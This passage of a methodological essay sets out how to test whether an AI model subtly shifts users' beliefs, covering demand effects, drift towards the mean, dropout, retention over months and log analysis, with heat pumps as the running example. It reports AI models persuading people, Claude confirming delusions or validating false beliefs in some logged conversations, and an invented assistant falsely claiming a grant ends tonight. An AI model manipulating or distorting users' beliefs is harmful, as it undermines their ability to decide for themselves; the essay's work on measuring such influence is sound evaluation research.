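Only the version without facts differed reliably from the standard dialogue. The second experiment involved 903 people and used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue, by 11.8 after a single tailored message and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs.

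The other comparisons in the first experiment could detect only large differences. They had 80% power for a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. When the persuasive aim was disclosed, for example, the fall in belief could have been anywhere from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger than in the standard dialogue. A later Bayesian analysis gave a 97% probability that this version kept at least half of the effect, but only 68% that it kept at least three quarters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that none of these features explains most of an 11-point fall, but it can't show what might produce a difference of 2 points.

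### What participants think the researcher wants

Participants in *Just the Facts* could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The page with the second rating opened with the words "Now that you've had a chance to converse with the AI" and repeated the participant's original claim. The group that discussed cats and dogs doesn't control for this, because such a chat wouldn't lead participants to think the researchers expected them to give up a conspiracy theory.

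The version without facts is a better test of demand effects. The AI still made clear that it thought the theory was false, so participants could guess the desired answer about as well as in the standard dialogue, yet belief fell by only 3.8 points. If about 1.4 of those points would have occurred after any chat, as in the second experiment, demand effects and the AI's stories and emotional appeals together account for about 2.4. Demand effects could still be larger in the standard dialogue if people are more willing to give the answer they think the researcher expects when they have a respectable argument for it.

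In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tested how far such guesses can move people's answers by telling some participants what the researchers expected. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants on eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or choosing how much to invest. In the investment task, some participants read that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to invest more than they normally would, while others read that the researchers expected them to invest less.

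The averages of the two groups are upper and lower limits on what people would have done if they weren't trying to please anyone. This assumes that people on average go along with the hint, and that the hint is at least as informative as what they would have guessed for themselves.

The gap between the "more" and "less" groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, ranging from almost zero to 0.29, and in most tasks it was not statistically significant. With stronger wording ("You will do us a favor if…"), the average gap rose to 0.6. De Quidt and colleagues also had people do a task twice, adding the strong wording the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved in the opposite direction, so the first assumption seems reasonable.

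Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, studied political attitudes, which are closer to the beliefs at issue here. They repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis beforehand. In one experiment, participants learned that the researchers expected people to prefer news from outlets friendly to their own party. Telling people the hypothesis did not make the results fit it better. Even offering a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis moved the results toward it in only some experiments, and only among workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

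The demand effects were probably weak partly because participants weren't paying attention. Many could not pick the hypothesis out of a list even after the researchers had stated it. Another reason is that a participant in an ordinary survey experiment sees only one version of the material and has to work out what the others look like. A conversation trial offers less protection against demand effects, because an assistant that praises heat pumps for ten minutes makes the expected direction of change obvious.

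Two other papers are similarly reassuring. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could change a result by strongly pressuring the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. Across four classic experiments and three groups of participants, this never eliminated or reversed the effect. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that their likely impact is limited.

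### Small for persuasion, large for a 2-point margin

Most of this literature concerns researchers who want to know whether an effect exists and which way it goes. On the heat-pump scale, where ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap that de Quidt and colleagues found with the milder wording corresponds to

0.13 · 25 = 3.25 points.

That is small beside a persuasion effect of 11 or 15 points, but it is larger than an equivalence margin of 2 points. Mummolo and Peterson reach a similar figure with a different method. They measured how people who had correctly guessed the hypothesis of one experiment responded in the next. The treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger among these people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Assuming the difference was real, and given that such people made up about 38% of the sample, they calculated that demand could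 inflate an average effect by 2 to 3 points. They make an explicit exception for studies of very small effects, which include tests of a path-specific assistant.

A tester can apply the bounding method to a comparison of two assistants. Just before the second rating, half of each assistant's users read that the researchers expect a higher rating than people would normally give, and the other half read that they expect a lower one. Hints before the conversation could change what people ask the assistant and how they read its replies, which would defeat the purpose. If *P* is the average rating among users of the path-specific assistant and *D* the average among users of the default one, the limits on the difference are

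lowest: *P*(lower hint) − *D*(higher hint)

highest: *P*(higher hint) − *D*(lower hint)

De Quidt and colleagues used limits of this kind to study whether pay makes people work harder at pressing two keys in turn. With the mild wording, the effect of pay lay between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With the strong wording, the range widened to 0.23–1.21 but still excluded zero.

The limits are much less helpful for an equivalence test. The distance between them is the sum of the two groups' gaps, here 3.25 + 3.25 = 6.5 points. Even if the two assistants had the same effect, the limits would run from −3.25 to +3.25, and adding participants would not bring them inside a margin of 2. They could fit only if the average gap were below 2 points, or 0.08 standard deviations. This may well be true of a dull question about heating bills, but the tester has to show it. Showing it with the regression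 described earlier takes about 700 people per hint for each assistant if the true gap is zero.

A less demanding approach is to compare people who read the same hint, which makes the two groups' guesses about the study more alike. The tester calculates *P*(higher hint) − *D*(higher hint) and *P*(lower hint) − *D*(lower hint), then averages them. This uses every participant, so it needs hardly any more people than an ordinary comparison. In the key-pressing experiment, all such estimates were within 10% of the conventional one.

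The correction isn't perfect. If participants completely believe the hint, their own guesses no longer matter. If they only partly believe it, the same hint still reduces the bias when the two groups' guesses point in opposite directions and the hint is informative enough. When both groups guess in the same direction, a hint in the other direction could make the bias worse. Reporting both comparisons and their average would show how much the choice of hint matters.

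### When demand cancels and when it doesn't

A demand effect does not always bias a comparison between groups:

measured difference = real difference + (demand among path-specific users − demand among default users)

If both groups try equally hard to please the researcher, the bracketed term is zero. Random assignment does not guarantee equal effort, because the conversations themselves can give the groups different ideas about what the study is for. The figures below are invented.

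| What participants experience | Demand, path-specific users | Demand, default users | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assistants give balanced answers | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Only the path-specific assistant openly recommends heat pumps, and its users oblige | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Only the path-specific assistant openly recommends heat pumps, and its users resist | −1.5 | +0.5 | −2 |

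In the last case, a real push of 2 points would vanish from the results and the assistant would pass.

In a reversal test, demand effects can make the training look more effective than it is. Suppose the two ordinary copies openly argue for opposite sides, with real effects of +2 and −2 points, and demand effects add one more point in each direction. The measured gap is then 6 points instead of 4. The two path-specific copies behave alike, so demand effects add nothing to the gap between them, and the training appears to have removed 6 points of influence when it removed 4.

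Resistance is a serious possibility. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that companies and others can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

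This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where disclosing the persuasive aim cut the effect by only about a sixth. But that estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with a cut of half, and the messages also differed. Participants in *Just the Facts* who learned that the AI would try to change their mind also read that it was "neutral and non-judgmental", whereas Orchinik and Rand told people that it might be biased. Revealing an assistant's stance can therefore change how much it really persuades people, as well as what they think the researcher wants. If a test reveals the stance and finds the same shift, demand effects could still be present, because revealing the stance may have increased both demand and resistance, and the two may have cancelled out.

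In one experiment, some participants read the general warning and also learned which side the model would take. This made it easier for them to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but their views changed about as much as those of participants who read only the general warning. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a demand effect of 2 or 3 points, but there was no sign of a large one.

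These results matter for the wording of consent forms. People in the positive control group deserve a warning, but it might halve the effect the group is meant to demonstrate. All groups should read the same form, and the tester should check in a pilot that the positive control still works with it. Advertising the trial as a study of AI manipulation would probably put everyone on guard, so a neutral title such as "Talking to an AI about home heating" is better.

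### Follow-up surveys in disguise

An obfuscated follow-up asks the same people the same question later, in what appears to be an unrelated survey. If participants don't connect it with the conversation, they have no reason to give the answer that the first researcher wanted. Haaland and colleagues describe how two of them did this in earlier research:

1. They worked with a market research company whose members regularly receive invitations to surveys.
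2. The invitation to the second survey mentioned only the pay and the expected length.
3. The two surveys had different consent forms.
4. The second survey opened with questions about age, education and so on, as though the researchers knew nothing about the participants.
5. Questions on unrelated subjects came before the ones that mattered.

The question about heat pumps could appear among others about holidays, public transport and food prices. The statement should keep its exact wording, but the survey shouldn't mention AI or show people their earlier ratings. At the end, the tester can ask people what they think the survey was about and whether it reminded them of another one.

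If the groups still differ in the disguised survey, that is strong evidence that beliefs really changed. If the difference disappears, people may have been trying to please the researcher in the first survey, or they may have forgotten what the assistant wrote. The tester can separate these explanations by randomly giving half of each group an open follow-up on the same day, introduced as the second part of the AI study. Forgetting should affect both versions equally, so if the difference between the assistants is 3 points in the open version and 1 point in the disguised one, demand probably accounts for about 2 of the 3 points.

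Disguising the follow-up also delays the debrief, because telling people the study's purpose right after the conversation would ruin the disguise. But leaving a positive control group with false beliefs for weeks is hard to justify. It seems reasonable to debrief that group immediately and disguise the follow-up only for the path-specific and default groups, whose assistants were not instructed to mislead anyone.

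Haaland and colleagues list partial remedies for trials that can't include a second survey. Anonymous answers and choices with real money attached give people less reason to please the researcher. Researchers can also give participants another reason to read the material, such as proofreading it, and a tester could ask people to judge how clear the assistant's replies are. Asking participants at the end what they think the study was for is easy, but those who guess correctly may differ from the rest in other ways. Comparing how much the two groups' views shifted is therefore more useful for flagging a possible demand effect than for correcting it.

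### Drift back towards the average

Regression to the mean, the drift of extreme ratings back towards the average, is easy to predict. If nothing has really changed and the correlation between two ratings is *r*, the expected second rating is

mean + *r* · (first rating − mean).

With a mean of 50 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second ratings, people who start at 80 will end at 74 on average, and people who start at 20 will end at 26. These movements cancel over a whole sample, but not when researchers select people by their first rating. Suppose a tester recruits only people who rate "a heat pump would cut my heating bill" at 50 or above. If ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, these people start at about 70 on average and end at about 66. An assistant that had no effect would appear to lower belief by 4 points, twice the margin.

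Costello and colleagues selected people in this way, so they needed the unrelated chat as a comparison. Ratings fell by 1.4 points in that group, which includes the drift, and subtracting this fall leaves an effect of about 13 points for the standard dialogue. Regression also moves people with the most extreme starting ratings furthest, but the effect relative to the unrelated chat did not detectably depend on the starting rating. The first experiment had no unrelated-chat group, so every fall in its table, including the 9.1 points with disclosure, probably includes a point or more of drift.

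Orchinik and Rand had a model argue against each participant's initial view, except near the middle of the scale, where its side was chosen at random. Drift and persuasion would therefore move most participants' answers in the same direction, so Orchinik and Rand warn against reading the raw change of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning as a clean estimate of persuasion. Their estimate of the warning's effect is unaffected, because participants were randomly assigned to the groups and drift was equally likely in each.

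A tester who has to select people by their beliefs can collect two ratings before the conversation, using the first for selection and the second as the baseline. Most of the regression to the mean caused by selection will then occur between the two ratings, before the conversation begins.

### Reflection prompted by the questions

Asking people to explain a belief can weaken it, because they may notice how little they know. In *Just the Facts*, participants normally wrote out their evidence before the first rating. Costello and colleagues worried that this order might affect the first rating, and hence the measured change, so they had one group rate the belief before explaining it. Any weakening caused by the explanation would then have added to that group's fall between the two ratings. The group's ratings fell by 10.3 points, slightly less than the 10.9 with the standard order. Neither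 the falls nor the first ratings (82.5 and 80.5) differed significantly. The comparison does not rule out a difference of 3 or 4 points.

They also considered a narrower explanation. The statement that participants rated often included their own evidence, so someone might have lowered the rating after conceding a detail about, say, a photograph, while still believing the theory. If that explained the drop in ratings, leaving the evidence out of the statement should have made the drop smaller, but ratings still fell by 13.3 points. A tester should still keep reasons out of the statements, since the assistant might correct the reason without changing the belief. For example, "A heat pump would cut my heating bill" is better than "A heat pump would cut my heating bill because electricity is getting cheaper".

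Giving every group the same questions in the same order removes most of this problem from comparisons between groups. But an assistant may itself ask "What makes you think so?", and people may change their minds while answering. That is also influence, but it is very different from arguing for a side. To measure how much of the shift comes from such questions, the tester can add a group whose chatbot asks open questions about heat pumps and never gives information or an opinion.

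### People who leave before the end

People who leave during the conversation can create an apparent push as well as hide a real one. The resulting error in a group's average shift is easy to calculate:

true average − measured average = share who left · (average shift of leavers − average shift of stayers).

The leavers' shift is unknown, but a tester can calculate how far it would have to differ from the stayers' to distort the result. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of people left after starting the standard dialogue, compared with 2.4% for the unrelated chat and 0.8% for the single message. Chance would not readily explain these differences. With 5.1% leaving, the leavers' average shift would have to differ from the stayers' by about 39 points to cause an error of 2 points. When Costello and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their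 mind, the standard dialogue's advantage over the unrelated chat fell only from 13.2 to 12.5 points.

Even that small adjustment of 0.7 points would reduce a 2-point margin by about a third, and dropout can be much higher. In the second of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, 7.9% of the group without a warning and 11.6% of the group that learned the model's side left after random assignment. With 11.6% dropout, a 17-point difference between leavers and stayers would bias the group's average by about 2 points.

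The reasons people leave also matter. Eight of the 26 people who left the *Just the Facts* experiment did so after a technical failure kept them from receiving the AI's first message. Such failures probably have nothing to do with people's beliefs, so the tester should log them separately. But even without these cases, the standard dialogue group lost more people than the other groups. Some may have been bored, and others may have disliked having an AI contradict them. If the people most resistant to persuasion leave, the assistant will look more persuasive than it is.

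Keeping conversations the same length across groups helps keep dropout equal. The tester can also offer full pay to anyone who wants to stop, if they answer the main question first. Excluding people after random assignment causes the same problem as dropout, so attention checks and eligibility questions should come before assignment. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues assigned people to groups before they had named a conspiracy theory. They improved on this in the second by assigning people after the first rating.

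### Participants who let an AI answer

Online participants are paid for each survey they finish, so some may use a chatbot to answer quickly, and its ratings don't measure anyone's beliefs. If 10% of participants are chatbots whose ratings never change, a 2.5-point shift among the human participants would be measured as 2.25 points, making the assistant slightly more likely to pass. Chatbots that respond as if persuaded can instead create a false shift. Suppose 10% of each group are chatbots that raise their ratings by 20 points after talking to the path-specific assistant but not after talking to the default one. The measured difference would be 2 points even if no human had changed their mind.

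*Just the Facts* began with a CAPTCHA, which only eight people failed in the first experiment. Participants then wrote a few sentences about why they were taking the survey, and a language model scored the answer's coherence from 0 to 10. The model's instructions mentioned the use of AI tools as one reason for excluding people, but AI-written answers are usually coherent, so this screen probably caught careless people more reliably than people using a chatbot. In the second experiment, the model that checked whether participants had described a conspiracy theory also had instructions to reject text that seemed automated.

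A tester can add checks that don't depend on the quality of the writing. The survey page can record whether people type or paste their answers, and how long they take to read each reply. Some people draft their answers elsewhere, so pasting doesn't prove cheating. The tester should therefore set the exclusion rule in advance and apply it to text from before random assignment. If participants behave suspiciously during the conversation, it is better to report the results with and without them.

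The most convincing check is to run part of the trial in a supervised room, with no phones and no other browser windows. A few hundred supervised participants would be too few to estimate a 2-point push, but enough to compare typing patterns, reading times and the correlation between first and second ratings with those of the online groups. The trial should also ask online participants at the end whether they used another AI to check what the assistant told them. Even if those who did answered every question honestly, their final ratings reflect the influence of two assistants.

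## Following users up over weeks and months

A rating taken minutes after a conversation measures how far a user's belief has moved at that moment. If the user decides weeks later whether to buy a heat pump, they may have forgotten most of what the assistant wrote by then, or they may have talked to it forty more times. An immediate rating can therefore overstate the assistant's influence, because shifts fade, or understate it, because small shifts may add up or appear late.

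### How much of a shift remains

Retention is the share of the immediate difference between groups that remains at a later follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about political issues again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, and found retention of 36% for one set of conversations and 42% for another.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, tried to change people's opinions on UK policies by text. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated their opinions again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% of it remained. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4,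 indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, an AI model had raised donations to a children's charity by 21p out of a £1 bonus. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, the effect was no longer detectable.

Testers should collect ratings soon after the conversation as well as months later. These models were instructed to persuade, yet after several months their estimated effect was below the 2-point margin of the heat-pump trial. If testers used only late ratings, almost any assistant would look harmless.

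Some shifts last much longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. In the first of their two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more than after an unrelated chat. Two months later, it had changed by a further 0.03 points (95% interval −2.24 to 2.31). In September 2026, they corrected the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 in the study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). They still report that the effect remained after two months.

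In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) adapted the same procedure to misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Their results show why a follow-up needs a comparison group as much as the first rating does. The table gives average belief, from 0 to 100, among people who answered every time.

| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
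|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the misconception | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Chat about something else | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Judging by the first row alone, people kept 88% of the fall in belief. But the gap between the rows shrank from 33 points to 18, so only 55% of the effect remained. About two thirds of that shrinkage came from a later fall in belief among the people who had chatted about something else. Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's most strongly held misconception, so some drift back towards the average was likely. The drift probably didn't show up in the first few minutes because people could still remember their first answer.

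A third group read a textbook passage instead. The AI's advantage over the passage was 9.8 points immediately afterward and 8.1 points two months later. Corbett and Tangen describe the two methods as converging because the second difference was not statistically significant, but the estimated advantage had shrunk by only 1.7 points.

Two-week follow-ups are less informative. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) used a chatbot to make people more willing to accept that their beliefs might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points on a seven-point scale, both immediately and after 14 days. They report no detectable decay, but the confidence interval is wide enough that half the effect could have disappeared.

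The evidence that an effect can grow on its own is weaker still. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the difference between the persuasive and neutral chatbots on an index of persuasion rose from 0.107 to 0.128 over two weeks, and the standardised effects also rose. But only 47 people returned, all recruited through one university, and the immediate and later ratings did not differ significantly. The test result implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.25 for the later difference, so the effect could have more than doubled or almost vanished.

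The table sets these follow-ups side by side. The ranges are rough, because they treat the immediate effect as if it were known exactly.

| Subject | Delay | People at the start | Missing at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 14–16 days | 53 | 11% | 120% (4% to 235%) |
| Intellectual humility | 14 days | 400 | 14% | 100% (50% to 150%) |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | 748 | 14% | 100% (86% to 114%) |
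| Psychology misconceptions | 2 months | 375 | 13% | 55% (28% to 81%) |
| UK policies | 5–10 months | 4,055 | 31% | 14% (3% to 26%) |

Retention is lowest after the longest delay, but the trials also covered different topics. Someone who learns why a particular conspiracy theory is false may never hear it defended again, whereas people keep hearing arguments about government policy from the news and from friends. These trials can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of topic, so a tester shouldn't assume that a retention rate measured on one topic applies to another.

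### Shifts that build up or arrive late

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had a single conversation with a warmer or colder version of the model and answered the final questions a month later. Warmth had no detectable effect on their belief that AI is actually conscious (0.88 points), compared with an effect of 4.93 points among people who had chatted every weekday for a month. The month of chats also made people who used the warm versions 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship, while the single chat had no detectable effect on that interest.

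The difference between the two trials could come from timing rather than repetition. The people with one chat had gone a month without the model when they answered, while the others had just finished talking to it. A single chat might have moved beliefs by several points that had since faded. The researchers also didn't assign people at random between the two trials.

Some effects grew with use and others didn't. On the first day, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Their sadness at the end of conversations increased, especially in the last week. People settled within the first week on whether they saw the model as a friend or a tool. A tester who followed only one of these measures could conclude that influence grows, fades or stays the same, depending on the measure.

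Repeated use may also change how people judge things for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people sort real news from fake over a month. Discussing an item with an AI model improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But by week 4, their unaided accuracy on new items, tested straight after the AI discussions, was 15.3% lower than at the start. In the test before the discussions, unaided accuracy did not change significantly. Everyone used the AI, so fatigue, boredom or harder items could also explain the drop.

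A shift might not be visible at first. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants argued against their own political position while an AI partner defended it. The researchers suggest that the AI's eloquent arguments limited attitude change at first, but that participants forgot those arguments sooner than their own. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and 27% of the completed submissions from the first session had failed quality checks.

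### How a small weekly push could add up

Suppose each conversation with a path-specific assistant, as a side effect, makes users 1 point keener on heat pumps than a conversation with the default assistant would. Suppose also that they talk to it once a week and that 40% of any shift remains after four weeks. These are assumptions for a simple model, and the 40% comes from the one-month follow-up on political issues.

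If shifts fade at a constant rate, the share that survives each week is *r* = 0.4^(1/4) ≈ 0.795. After *n* conversations, the total shift is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*n* − 1) = (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*).

| Weekly conversations | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total shift (points) | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

The total levels off near 5 points, where the amount that fades each week equals the amount added. This assistant would pass a large enough single-session trial with a 2-point margin, but the total for its regular users would exceed 2 points by their third conversation. To keep the total below 2 points indefinitely, each conversation would have to add less than 0.41 points. A single-session trial would need about 23,000 people per group to show that.

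The answer depends heavily on retention. With Corbett and Tangen's 55% over two months, the same weekly push would level off near 14 points.

Shifts probably don't fade at a constant rate, either. If 40% of a shift survived each month, only about 0.01% would survive ten months, far less than the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found after 5 to 10 months. Their models and issues differed from those in the one-month follow-up, but the gap is so large that part of a shift probably fades within weeks while another part lasts. If 10% of each push never fades, and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% overall after a month, the total reaches about 9 points after a year of weekly conversations and keeps rising.

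Other departures from the model would make the total smaller. A user who has already heard the case for heat pumps may not move again when the assistant repeats it. If each push were half the size of the one before, the total would level off at about 1.3 points. News, friends and a high electricity bill can also move beliefs back. But people tend to find a claim more believable the more often they hear it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Growing trust in the assistant could also strengthen later pushes.

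A fixed state could also let the assistant's influence accumulate across conversations. If the designers reset that state to the user's current views before each conversation, a shift the assistant accidentally caused last week is treated as the user's own opinion. The same can happen within a single conversation to a shift caused by an earlier reply.

### A trial with repeated sessions

Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound an effect. A validation trial can test this by giving each participant the same assistant for weeks. If participants switched between assistants, the trial would measure a mixture of influences. A single session would also miss any strategy that takes time. For example, an ordinary assistant might win a user's trust in the first week and get better ratings in the third because of it.

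The daily trial by Kirk and colleagues is the closest precedent. Its 2,028 participants had conversations of 5 to 10 minutes and each kept the same version of the model for four weeks, and 89% of them finished. To tell whether a shift builds up over repeated use or comes from the latest conversation, a tester should add four groups that talk to an assistant only once, and assign everyone at random. Two groups would use the path-specific assistant, one at the beginning and one in the final week, and the other two would use the default assistant on the same schedule. If repeated use leaves a larger difference between the assistants than one recent conversation does, the shift has built up.

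Twelve weekly conversations would reach 94% of the final level in the simple model, so a limit of 2 points on that level corresponds to a margin of about 1.87 at the end of the trial. People's first and last ratings will probably correlate less over three months than over ten minutes. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the trial needs about 1,560 people per group at the end, or 1,770 at the start if 12% drop out. That comes to about 21,000 conversations per group, nearly as many as in the single-session trial with 23,000 people. But the longer trial measures accumulation, which researchers would have to assume in a single-session trial.

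People should rate the main statement before the first conversation, after it, halfway through and at the end, then one and three months later. Asking every week would encourage them to repeat old answers. The last rating can use the disguised survey described earlier.

Studies that follow users over repeated sessions need to record their beliefs before the first one. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned Italian adults to one of four language models and had them discuss the same topic with it in four weekly sessions. After each session, participants reported how much the conversation had changed their views. They had never rated the belief itself beforehand, so no one can calculate how far it shifted, and people's own reports of change are unreliable. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 completed every session and passed the quality checks.

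Over several weeks, many participants will also talk to other assistants. In a survey before Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of participants said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Suppose that 30% of each group also ask another assistant about heat pumps, and that its answers remove any difference between those participants. A real difference of 3 points between the groups would then be measured as 2.1 points, and the path-specific assistant would be more likely to pass the test.

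Excluding those participants would cause the same problem as dropout, especially if the path-specific assistant is less helpful and more of its users turn to other assistants as a result. It is better to keep them in the analysis, ask at each follow-up which other assistants they used and for what, and report whether the groups differ. Making the test assistant free and full-featured for the length of the trial would give participants less reason to use others.

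### People who miss a follow-up

Between waves, some people drop out because they change their email address, lose interest or decide the pay is too low. If their reasons are related to things the tester measured at the start, reweighting can correct for the dropout.

Suppose half the participants are under 40 and have a lasting shift of 3 points, while the older half have a shift of 1 point. The true average is 2. If 60% of the younger people and 90% of the older ones return, the average among those who return is only 1.8. Weighting each person who returns by one divided by their group's return rate brings the average back to 2. But no weighting can correct the average if people leave because of something the tester didn't measure, such as the shift itself.

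Researchers can put limits on an effect without knowing why people dropped out. In Corbett and Tangen's study, 88.8% of the people who discussed their misconception returned after two months, compared with 80.0% of those who chatted about something else. A method called Lee bounds evens out the return rates by removing people from the group with more returners, here about 10% of the first group's returners. Removing those with the highest ratings gives one limit on the difference between the groups, and removing those with the lowest gives the other. The method assumes that discussing the misconception made no one less likely to return.

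If the heat-pump trial had the same return rates and an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points, the limits would be about 2.9 points either side of the measured difference. That is too wide for a 2-point margin, even before adding sampling error. With return rates of 88% in one group and 87% in the other, the limits would be only about 0.45 points either side. For this method, similar dropout in the two groups matters more than low dropout overall. Hackenburg and colleagues applied both reweighting and bounding to their long follow-up, and the AI models' advantage over humans held.

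Costello and colleagues made the same check as in *Just the Facts*. They assumed that the 14% of people who missed the follow-up had returned to their first rating, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. This assumption is cautious when researchers want to show that a shift lasts, but in a safety test it favors the assistant by making it look less influential. The tester should therefore also calculate the result as if everyone who left had kept their full immediate shift.

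### What conversation logs add

Even a large trial will miss rare patterns that show up in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. In 0.076% of conversations, the potential to distort beliefs was severe, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. At that rate, a trial with 964 people per group and one conversation each would average fewer than one such case per group.

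Testers can therefore use logs to choose which subjects to put into a trial. Moderate or severe potential for one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, which a trial only about heat pumps would not cover.

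The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. This would be expected if ratings reward an assistant for changing beliefs, but it doesn't show that the changed belief caused the higher rating. The share was below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret.

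In the same data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The models had changed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and different people may have been leaving ratings.

Researchers can't tell from logs how much Claude changed a user's mind unless the user rated their belief beforehand. A user who writes "you've opened my eyes" may have been mostly convinced already. Researchers also need a comparison group to estimate what the same user would have believed after talking to another assistant. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't follow a user from one week to the next, and they could detect that someone regretted taking Claude's advice only if the person said so in that same conversation. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs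 in 0.048% of conversations, and they think this figure is probably too low.

A developer could make the missing comparison by randomly assigning consenting users to the path-specific or default assistant for several months and running the same classifier on both sets of logs. If users adopt false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations with the default assistant, detecting a reduction by half with 80% power would take about 98,000 conversations per group, and more if the same users contribute many of them. A random sample of those users could also rate a few beliefs at the start and end, which would show whether differences in the logs correspond to differences in what people believe.

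## Telling manipulation from information

A tester can't tell from a change in ratings alone whether an assistant informed a user or manipulated them. Suppose a man and his sister give heat pumps the same rating, and both ratings rise by 10 points after each talks to a different assistant. His assistant told him about a government grant, and hers falsely told her that the grant ends tonight. Most people would say that the first assistant informed its user and the second manipulated her. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs evidence about how the shift came about, and has to decide what would make it harmful.

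### Where the harm lies

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation by how it works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. The paper also distinguishes process harms, which come from the manipulation itself, from outcome harms, which come from what the person goes on to believe or do.

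Either harm can occur without the other. If the sister ignores the false deadline, she has suffered a process harm but no outcome harm. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, an AI uses honest arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder.

People who locate the harm in the process think the ignored lie still wronged the sister, because it failed to respect her judgement, while people who look only at outcomes think nothing bad happened to her. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process, partly because people agree more widely that manipulation is bad than about which outcomes are bad. For example, counting calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The researchers also expect manipulation to cause bad outcomes, since it makes a well-informed choice less likely.

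The distinction is hard to apply to a real conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client about his body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

European law gives more weight to outcomes, though the method also matters. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. A 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues covered manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they would not otherwise have made.

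A rule like this would not cover a lie that the user ignores, or most 2-point shifts in opinions about heat pumps. A randomised trial can estimate what people would otherwise have decided, but researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to test whether an assistant would cause it, so they have to measure small harms and argue from those to larger ones.

### Recording what the assistant does

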